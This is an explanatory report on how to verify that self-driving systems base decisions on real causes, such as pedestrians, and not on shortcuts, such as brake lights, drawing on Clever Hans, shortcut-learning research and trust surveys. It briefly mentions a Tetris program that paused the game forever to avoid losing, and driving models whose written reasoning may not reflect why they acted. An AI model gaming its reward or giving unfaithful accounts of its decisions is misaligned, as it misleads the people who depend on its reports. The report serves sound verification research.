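# Verifying that autonomous systems reason robustly and do not rely on shortcuts

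## What a shortcut is and which systems are in question

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions about sums, dates, written words and musical chords, mostly by tapping a hoof. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, a physiologist and the director of the zoo, watched von Osten and found no trick. Von Osten was probably not cheating, and Hans also answered strangers correctly when he was away.

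But Hans could not count. Later that autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran experiments on the horse with Carl Stumpf of the University of Berlin. He published his account in German in 1907 and in English as *Clever Hans* (1911). He varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When the questioner had seen the number card, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present had seen it, he was right in 8% of 49. In a test of addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum, and he got 3 right out of 31. When the men also knew the sum, he got 29 out of 31. Pfungst then fitted large blinders to the horse's head. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

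The cue was a movement so slight that experienced observers had missed it. After asking a question, people bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, people jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, did not move until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results.

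A self-driving car can be in the same position as the horse. It may stop at the right moments because of what its designers care about, or because of something that usually accompanies it. A record of correct stops cannot establish which, just as von Osten's exhibitions could not establish how the horse reached its answers. People deciding whether to trust such a system therefore need evidence about how it makes decisions, as well as evidence that its decisions have been good so far.

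*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave the standard definition of this problem for machines. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but fails when the cue it uses no longer accompanies the real cause. A system that instead solves the intended problem does the task its designers want done, using the features of the world that ought to determine the decision.

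Geirhos and colleagues' simplest illustration of a shortcut is a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: one uses shape, one uses the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one uses position. The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. The training pictures did not distinguish the rule people wanted, shape, from the other two.

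The usual way of testing a learning system could not have exposed this rule. Engineers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts contain the same coincidences. Exposing the rule takes a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token that appeared on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate.

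### A car at a crossing

Suppose a car is following another towards a pedestrian crossing, where a woman is about to step off the kerb. The car in front brakes, and the car behind brakes too. It may have braked because its sensors picked up the woman, or because of the other car's brake lights. The two occur together so often in ordinary traffic that thousands of recorded approaches might not show which one the car behind responded to, unless in some of them only one was present.

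| Situation | Car that responds to the pedestrian | Car that responds only to brake lights |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out, car ahead brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| No pedestrian, car ahead drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrian steps out, no car ahead | Brakes | Drives on |
| No pedestrian, a car far ahead touches its brakes | Drives on | Brakes |

The failure in the third row is fatal. The one in the fourth is a nuisance, but it is just as informative. A car should still slow for brake lights, as any sensible driver does, to avoid hitting the car in front. Brake lights become a shortcut when the car relies on them instead of detecting the pedestrian.

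### From sensors to a path

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls a system autonomous when people tell it what to achieve and it works out how, with little human intervention, in surroundings nobody can fully predict. A robot on an assembly line is only automated by this standard, because the factory controls everything it will meet. Driverless taxis clearly qualify, and they are no longer experimental. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs them in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

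Engineers have three main designs for getting from sensor readings to a path. The oldest is a chain of separate modules, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect data, and a localisation module works out where the vehicle is on a map. A perception module finds and classifies the objects around it. A prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, a planning module produces a safe and comfortable path, and a control module turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. At the crossing, an engineer can look at what passed between the modules and see whether the perception module reported a pedestrian. If it did not and the car braked anyway, the car braked for some reason other than a detected pedestrian. Being able to check this is an advantage,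 but a limited one, because the modules are often learned too and any of them can contain a shortcut.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network that turns raw sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's move to this design to 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software dropped thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so it can form whatever internal representations best serve the final output, and no stage has to correspond to a concept such as "pedestrian". According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), tracing an error in such a model to its source or justifying what the model did is often difficult.

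The third design is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and text and produces both language and a driving path. One example is NVIDIA's Alpamayo. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes its input as images from several cameras, a text prompt and the car's own recent motion. This motion is part of the car's "ego status", the engineering term for the speed, acceleration and recent path that a model receives as input. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains that a vision encoder turns the images into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. A language decoder then writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing".

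Another component, the action expert, produces the path. In training, engineers take a recorded action *a* (a series of acceleration and curvature values) and some random noise *ε*, and blend them as *z* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*, with *t* between 0 and 1. The action expert learns to output the direction *a* − *ε*, which leads from the noise to the action. On the road, it starts from pure noise and follows the learned direction in steps until it has a usable series of values, which the software converts into a path. Throughout, the action expert has access to the language model's stored internal values for the images, the car's motion and the written reasons, so the path can depend on the images without passing through the text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes extra training meant to keep the text and the path consistent, but the path can be consistent with the text without depending on it. The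 text, also called stated reasoning or chain of thought, therefore cannot be assumed to be a reliable record of why the car braked.

These designs overlap in practice. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes VLA systems in which one model does everything from dual systems, where a language model gives high-level guidance and a faster driving module acts. Waymo's design partly resembles the second kind. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs recognisable objects, a slower vision-language model for scenes that need more interpretation, and checks on the output while the car is driving. According to Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo said that purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates.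 Yet Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* emphasises. For someone looking for shortcuts, the architecture's label matters less than whether the system has intermediate outputs that an outsider can check, and whether the car's path actually depends on them.

### How the systems learn

Most of these systems first learn from demonstrations, which is called imitation learning. A fleet of cars records what human drivers saw and did, and the network learns to predict the human's steering and acceleration from the sensor data. This training rewards any rule that matches the human's action, and at the crossing a rule based on brake lights matches it very well. Causal confusion occurs when a system that learns from demonstrations mistakes a correlate or an effect of the expert's action for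 its cause.

Reinforcement learning usually comes second. The system acts, often in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for outcomes its designers want, such as wide safety margins and smooth braking. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect this stage to carry driving systems past human performance in rare and dangerous situations, since designers can generate them at will and reward safety directly. This could help a lot with the third row of the table, because a simulator can produce any number of pedestrians with no car ahead, as long as someone thinks to include them. But rewards also introduce new shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it would never lose.

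The two papers differ on whether more data helps. Nebot and Berrio Perez hold that models trained on fleet data generalise better because they have met a far wider range of situations. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020, mostly about image recognition, that shortcut opportunities do not go away when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Both can be right. A larger fleet will record more lone pedestrians, so relying on the brake-light rule will cause more errors in training. But things that occur together in traffic will also occur together in the recordings, however long the recordings are, and the rare exceptions may carry too little weight in training to correct a rule that is nearly always right.

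### What "reasoning" means

Reasoning here means whatever process leads from observations to a decision. The term implies nothing about consciousness, and the process need not involve words. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 130 methods for giving driving systems an explicit intermediate step between observation and action. In many of them, that step is a predicted image, a map of occupied space or a set of numbers no human can read. The paper defines reasoning more narrowly than this report does, leaving out ordinary perception and planning modules, but it makes a good case against tying reasoning to language. The words "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" have very different meanings, but the objects are much the same to a car that has to steer around them.

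In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule to machines, arguing that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This seems right as a rule about the burden of proof, but it does not show that any particular system is taking a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues add that neural networks certainly can acquire high-level abilities.

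### Correct outcomes and correct bases

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether that specification is the right one. Leahy and colleagues give a sample requirement that suits the crossing: on seeing a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away. A car that responds only to brake lights will meet this requirement in every test where another car leads the way, so verification by testing will pass it if the tests include no other cases. A car that detects pedestrians and always stops ten feet short of them also meets the requirement, but it will block the road by stopping for people who are standing at a bus stop and don't want to cross. This fault is in the specification, so only validation would find it.

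The brake-light car has a correct outcome without a correct basis, but a car may also brake because of the pedestrian and brake too late. Evidence about outcomes and evidence about the basis for a decision therefore can't replace each other. The specification could require that the decision to stop depend on the pedestrian, and one could then try to verify that, but this is hard to do. Leahy and colleagues point out that even the ten-foot rule spans three levels (how the system perceives a pedestrian, what it decides, and how it carries out the decision), and that behaviour any person would recognise as reasonable is very difficult to put into requirements.

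### The vocabulary of tests

Pfungst's experiments used a basic tool called an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one factor, with the rest held fixed, to see whether the decision depends on it. He changed whether the questioner knew the answer but kept the question the same. At the crossing, a tester would edit the camera images to remove the pedestrian and keep the brake lights on, then to keep the pedestrian and turn the brake lights off, and compare the planned paths. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of tests for VLA models, uses a related distinction between active elements of a scene, which influence the driving decision, and dormant ones, which are visible but do not affect it.

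Ablation means removing an input or component, in training or in use, to see how much performance depends on it. The blinders were an ablation. Because a horse might answer badly just because blinders bother it, Pfungst left them on in both conditions and moved the questioner in and out of view. In an earlier attempt, von Osten had supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signs. Removing an input from a neural network carries the same two risks. The altered input may be unusual enough to impair the network's performance by itself, and the removed information may still reach it another way.

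Driving systems can be tested in open loop or in closed loop. An open-loop test gives the system a recorded drive and compares the path it plans with the path the human driver took. A common score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between corresponding points of the two paths; for *T* points it is (1/*T*) Σ ‖*p̂ₜ* − *pₜ*‖, where *p̂ₜ* is the planned position and *pₜ* the recorded one. The system's plan does not affect the recording. In a closed-loop test the system drives, usually in a simulator. Each action then changes the next observation, so errors can build on one another, as Tang and colleagues note. Failing to detect a pedestrian can therefore appear as a few metres of error in an open-loop test but as a collision in a closed-loop test.

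All such results hold for some set of conditions. A driving system's operational design domain is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to operate, and it helps determine which shortcuts matter. A rule that fails only in snow does little harm in a taxi service that stops when it snows, provided it does stop. Designers cannot avoid the failures of the brake-light rule in this way, because the domain of any car that drives in a city includes pedestrians at crossings with no car ahead.

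## What surveys and user experiments show about trust

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing they trust, so either can exist without the other. For example, von Osten's audiences trusted a horse that could not count. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) separates this attitude from trustworthiness, which assessors establish by judging the system against standards for qualities such as reliability, robustness and security.

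Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. For example, a passenger in a car that responds only to brake lights can reasonably trust it in a line of traffic, but not when it approaches a crossing on an empty road. Overreliance means depending on a system where it is not good enough, and underreliance means refusing its help where it would do well. Both terms describe what people do, which can differ from their attitude to the system. Someone may distrust a driverless taxi and still take it because there is no other way to get home.

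Drivers already trust the assistance systems in ordinary cars too much or too little. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) cites earlier research in which some drivers did other things while the system was steering, and many others switched it off or stopped using it.

### What people tell pollsters

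Most survey respondents do not want to ride in a driverless car. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports this for the United States, and *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports it for 29 countries combined. The January 2025 edition of the survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, had a similar result (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

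| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Whether they would be comfortable riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable, 7% extremely or very comfortable |
| Bautista and colleagues | About 42,000 adults in 29 countries, late 2022 to early 2026 | "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" (0 to 10) | 57% uncomfortable (0 to 3) |
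| Puma | 888 US drivers, January 2025 | Whether they would trust, or fear, riding in a self-driving vehicle | 13% would trust it, about 6 in 10 afraid |

AAA's 13% was up from 9% a year earlier, but the survey's margin of error was 4.4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. The AAA Foundation has run a longer series of surveys, with nearly 2,000 respondents in 2025. The foundation showed people a video about the levels of automation, then asked how much they would trust each level to make a crash less likely. Between 2019 and 2025, trust rose for Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver stays in charge. Trust fell for Levels 4 and 5, where the car drives itself in some conditions or in all of them. The foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and making illegal U-turns may have reduced trust, though its survey did not test this.

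Small differences in a survey question can matter a lot. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports that 73% of Britons are uncomfortable with driverless cars being allowed on UK roads. But the article's own table of YouGov results shows that the 73% were uncomfortable about riding in one. A person could easily refuse to ride in a driverless car without objecting to driverless cars on the road, or the reverse.

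Surveys differ even on what people have done. Pew found that 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car. Later in 2026, a survey by Cox Automotive, which sells services and software to the car trade, found that 18% had used a robotaxi, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Robotaxi services grew during the year, but probably not enough to explain a gap that size. A difference of a few points in how comfortable people say they are is therefore weak evidence, since even a plain question about past behaviour can give such different results.

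The surveys do agree that people who have taken a ride are more favourable. In Pew's sample, 40% of riders were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, against 5% of everyone else. Some of this gap must be selection, since nervous people are less likely to book a robotaxi. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that when Cox asked riders whether their view had changed, 83% said it had improved. That is better evidence that riding raises trust, although it depends on people remembering what they used to think.

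A smooth ride gives passengers little reason to trust a car more if its faults would rarely show. Suppose, for illustration, that a car with the brake-light shortcut makes a visible mistake on one ride in 10,000. The chance of a faultless ride is then 99.99% in that car and 100% in a perfectly sound one, so one smooth ride shifts the odds in favour of the sound car by a factor of 1/0.9999, or about 1.0001. After a hundred smooth rides, the factor is about 1.01. Cox found that 64% of people who had never used a robotaxi would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, but passengers could not find out whether it is by riding in one.

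Other influences on trust have even less to do with how the car drives. *Predicting Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 1,457 young adults and used machine learning to find which of their traits and opinions best predicted trust. The strongest predictors included beliefs about the cars' risks and benefits, trust in institutions, and previous experience, most of which a company could change with a good advertising campaign.

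### The husky and the wolf

In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's paper *"Why Should I Trust You?"* introduced LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's individual decisions. To see whether people would notice a bad image classifier, they deliberately trained one to tell huskies from wolves on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" when there was not.

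LIME intervenes on a photograph by dividing it into patches, hiding different combinations of them and recording how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple model *g* to the results, keeping Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² small while using only a few patches. Here *z* is an altered picture, *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for it, and π(*z*) gives more weight to pictures closer to the original. The patches with the largest weights in *g* are the explanation. For a husky that the classifier had called a wolf, LIME left the snow visible and greyed out the dog.

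The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. The classifier was right about eight, but it mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the students the same photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again.

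| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a feature it might be using | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than a third of a technically trained group trusted a classifier that was really detecting snow, even though two of the ten predictions they saw were revealing mistakes. Most of them stopped trusting it after seeing the explanations. At least one person must have trusted it even after naming snow, because more than two people still trusted it and only two of the 27 failed to name snow.

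All the students in the experiment saw a bad classifier, so it doesn't show whether the same explanations would have preserved trust in a good one or made people suspicious of any classifier. Asking the students the same question twice may also have suggested to them that something was wrong. Snow is an easy shortcut to spot in a picture. If the classifier had relied on a slight difference in how the photographs were compressed, the students might not have been able to interpret the highlighted patches.

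Still, the students learned something true from the explanations because LIME, rather than the classifier itself, generated them by altering the pictures and recording how the classifier's output changed. The same reasoning does not apply to a driving model that produces its own commentary.

### Explanations in the car

In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with an automatic braking function and varied the spoken message that came just before the car braked. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers liked the "why" message best, but those who heard both drove most safely, even though the combination made them feel worse.

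The messages in that experiment were true, but *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that contained errors, in a simulated driving study with 232 participants. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with the explanations and more inclined to want control themselves. They also lowered people's ratings of how well the car drove, although the driving was identical. These effects were larger when the errors were more serious or the situation was more dangerous.

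Participants had some reason to rate the car lower. A car that announces a cyclist where there is none may have faulty perception, which would also affect its driving. But participants could only react to errors they noticed. At the crossing, a car might announce that it is slowing for a pedestrian when it is actually responding to the brake lights ahead. A passenger who sees a woman at the kerb is reassured, because they can check that she is there but not why the car slowed.

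Even empty explanations may reassure people. Eiband and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) with a prototype program that recommended food. One group of participants got real explanations, another got explanations that conveyed no information, and a third got none. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. With only 30 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference, and the stakes are much lower in choosing food than in driving. The result is still a warning, because current VLA models can produce a fluent and specific reason for every manoeuvre. Testing whether those reasons are faithful requires changing the model's inputs or its text and measuring how the path changes.

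### From the laboratory to the road

None of these studies measures how a car behaves, and they don't reliably predict how people will behave around one. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults in October 2025, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, and 85% would choose a human driver if cost and convenience were equal. YouGov did not ask what they would do if the driverless taxi were cheaper or came sooner. People in a simulator know that nothing can hit them, and they spend only an hour or so with the system, whereas overreliance on a real car may grow over months in which nothing goes wrong.

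In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, then released artificial smoke and set off the fire alarms. All 26 followed the robot's directions in the emergency, though half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes before. A questionnaire given to the same people the day before would probably not have predicted this. Some participants may have guessed that the smoke was fake, so the result doesn't show how often people would follow a bad robot in a real fire. But it makes it hard to assume that people will stop relying on a system after seeing it fail.

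### Human drivers and lifts

Trust in an autonomous system is warranted when it rests on evidence that would probably have been different if the system were unsound. Smooth rides and fluent explanations mostly fail this test, because a car that relies on a shortcut can produce both. Passengers cannot get much better evidence by themselves, since they cannot remove a pedestrian from the camera image and see whether the car still brakes. The manufacturer can, but it has a financial interest in the result. This is the argument for independent verification, in which someone with access to the system and no stake in the result looks for failures that passengers would not see. Chance and colleagues favour combining methods such as formal modelling and testing, and gaining confidence where the results agree.

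The public seems to want government safety requirements for driverless cars. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 2026) reports that 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group campaigns for such requirements and paid for the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

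One objection is that driverless cars should not have to meet a higher standard than taxis or lifts. People ride in taxis driven by strangers, and in lifts, without asking how the driver makes decisions or how the lift is controlled.

Lifts are an easier case than self-driving cars. Inspectors check them, so passengers don't have to. A lift also moves along one shaft between fixed floors, so engineers can list nearly everything its controller has to handle, and a mechanical brake grips the rails if the lift descends too fast, regardless of what the controller does. Driverless trains share some of these advantages, and people are more comfortable with them than with driverless cars. The AAA Foundation found that comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with robotaxis fell. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports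 that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. People may sense that a track is simpler than a street, or they may just be used to trains.

Requiring a complete and truthful account of a car's reasoning before anyone rides in it would hold the car to a standard that no taxi driver meets. An examiner licenses a learner after watching them drive for well under an hour, without inspecting their reasoning. People are also poor at identifying the reasons for their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why.

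A driving examiner can rely on a short test because she already knows a great deal about people. If a learner stops for a pedestrian while following another car, she can safely assume that he would also stop with no car in front. Human eyesight and the understanding of what a pedestrian is work the same way in both situations, and no learner arrives at the test believing that brake lights are the only reason to stop. We can't make the same assumption about a neural network. A shortcut in a robotaxi company's software also affects more cars than one bad driver does, because it is in every car that runs the software.

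The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks each passenger must understand the car, or that every step of its reasoning must be visible. But people still need some reason to expect good decisions in situations that the tests left out. With human drivers, that reason comes from long familiarity with other humans, but with a driverless car it has to come from something else, such as a safety record long enough to include the rare cases, or tests designed so that a car using the shortcut would fail them.

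## What theory says test results can prove

Suppose the two cars at the crossing, one that responds to pedestrians and one that responds only to brake lights, behave the same way in 98% of scenes. A tester who doesn't know which car she has tests it on 1,000 scenes picked at random. The two cars would behave differently in only about 20 of them. If the car that responds to pedestrians is always right, it scores 100% and the brake-light car scores about 98%. The tester could mistake the brake-light car for a good car with an occasional sensor fault.

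Both cars act the same way in the other 980 scenes, so those results don't help the tester tell them apart. The tester would learn just as much from 20 scenes that separate the two rules, such as one where a pedestrian steps out with no car ahead, and the brake-light car would score 0% on them.

The same is true if the cars are a little erratic. Suppose each departs from its rule at random in 5% of scenes. A correct decision in a separating scene is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely from the car that responds to pedestrians as from the other, and three in a row multiply the odds in its favour by 19³ = 6,859. A correct decision in any other scene leaves the odds unchanged.

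However, the tester has to suspect brake lights before she can build the 20 scenes. Random scenes don't require her to suspect anything, but they only expose disagreements common enough to appear in the sample. If the rules agreed in 99.99% of scenes, a random test of 1,000 scenes would have about a 90% chance of including none where they disagree, and the two cars would then get the same score.

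### Equal scores, different models

Engineers often have many such rules to choose between without knowing it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details of training then determine which model the engineers get.

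One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. For illustration, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early figures equally well. But in the standard model, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = *βD*. That is 30% for the first pair and under 5% for the second. More precise early data would not help, because only the later course of the epidemic distinguishes the two pairs.

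D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in neural networks by training 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same pictures with the same code. They changed only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. They also made 30 copies of a larger model. These copies all started from the same network, already trained on 300 million pictures, and differed only in the last stage of training.

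| Test pictures | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation, in points) | Larger model: mean accuracy (standard deviation, in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The copies of the network scored nearly the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores differed much more on pictures that were pixelated or had altered contrast. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of its score on the distorted ones. More data and a bigger network raised the average scores a great deal but did not remove the differences between copies. A stress test of a driving network is therefore evidence about that trained network only, not about the training procedure that produced it. If a company retrains its network,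 even on the same data, it has to run the tests again.

Some shortcuts improve the test score, and D'Amour and colleagues contrast these cases with underspecification. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctor's examination that the picture otherwise lacked, so the model with the best score had to use it. Brake lights can work the same way. If a parked van hides a pedestrian from a car but not from the driver ahead, a network that uses that driver's brake lights will score higher than one that ignores them. Retraining with new seeds and keeping the model with the best score would make this problem worse.

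### When an effect looks like a cause

Traces of a driver's own actions can mislead a learning system, just as another car's brake lights can at the crossing. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn from recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks match the recordings well, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

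Suppose, for example, that the camera takes ten pictures a second, the driver brakes for three seconds, and the light shows what he was doing one picture earlier. The light is on in 29 of the 30 pictures in which he brakes. A network that copies the light makes one mistake when he starts braking and one when he stops. The first mistake is on the only braking picture in which the driver had to decide to brake. Held-out recordings contain the same pattern, so the network does well on those too. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light. The light is off, so the car doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

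De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect in five simple control tasks and video games, including Pong. They gave one network the ordinary view and a second, identical network the same view plus the previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. The second network needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the first, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the first network did, but played worse.

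They found the same symptom in earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without the car's past path as an input.

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

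The collision figures vary a lot between runs, so the last row is weak evidence by itself. Wang and colleagues also did not trace the result to causal confusion. But ordinary overfitting is a poor explanation, since the network that received the past path did better on recordings it had never seen. The past path is part of the ego status that many current driving models receive.

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They describe each observation by *n* factors, any of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. First, they train one network to act under every possible set by hiding a random selection of factors at each training step. Then they use interventions to find the right set. In one version, they ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies for different sets disagree most. In the other, they let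 the policies act and compare their total rewards. Pong alone had 30 factors and so about a billion possible sets, so they estimate a weight for each factor instead of trying every set.

The method recovered most of the lost performance on the two control tasks within tens of trial runs when guided by rewards. Asking the expert worked on those tasks but not on the video games. Both versions depend on separating the observation into meaningful factors, which is far harder for a street than for Pong, and it would be too dangerous for a car to try out candidate sets of causes around real pedestrians. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids trial runs by assuming that the misleading cue is the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked.

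Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, call causal confusion the most significant reason why end-to-end driving models do worse in closed-loop tests than in open-loop ones. They attribute much of it to the human demonstrations, because drivers drift within a lane for reasons that cameras don't record. Their system, trained to follow both lane centres and human drivers, reached a mean success rate of 48.64% in a demanding simulator test.

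### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association is about what occurs together, such as how often a car brakes when there is a pedestrian in the recording. Intervention is about what happens when someone changes something, such as how often the car would brake if testers put a pedestrian in the scene. Pearl writes this probability as P(brake | do(pedestrian)), to distinguish it from the association, P(brake | pedestrian). A counterfactual is about a particular event that has already happened, such as whether a car that braked would have braked in the same scene without the pedestrian.

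Answers at one level of the causal hierarchy do not generally settle questions at the next. For the step from association to intervention, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

An example from *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why. If other cars brake mostly at intersections, a driving model may learn that intersections are a reason to slow down. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 80% of intersections and in 10% of other places. Suppose also that a human driver brakes 90% of the time when that car brakes and 10% of the time when it doesn't, whether or not he is at an intersection. Recordings will still show him braking at 74% of intersections (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and in 18% of other places.

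Pearl's back-door adjustment corrects for this. If *Z* stands for whether the car ahead brakes, then

P(brake | do(place)) = Σ P(brake | place, *Z*) P(*Z*), summed over the values of *Z*.

If half the scenes are at intersections, the car ahead brakes in 45% of all scenes. The formula then gives 46% (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1) both at intersections and elsewhere, so the intersection has no effect. But using the formula requires identifying and measuring every such *Z* and having recordings of every combination. If no car ever braked away from an intersection, the recordings would lack a number the formula needs. Tang, Zhou and colleagues can't list every *Z* on a street, so they group the network's internal representations of traffic and use the groups instead. This may reduce shortcuts, but it can't guarantee that the groups include the right *Z*.

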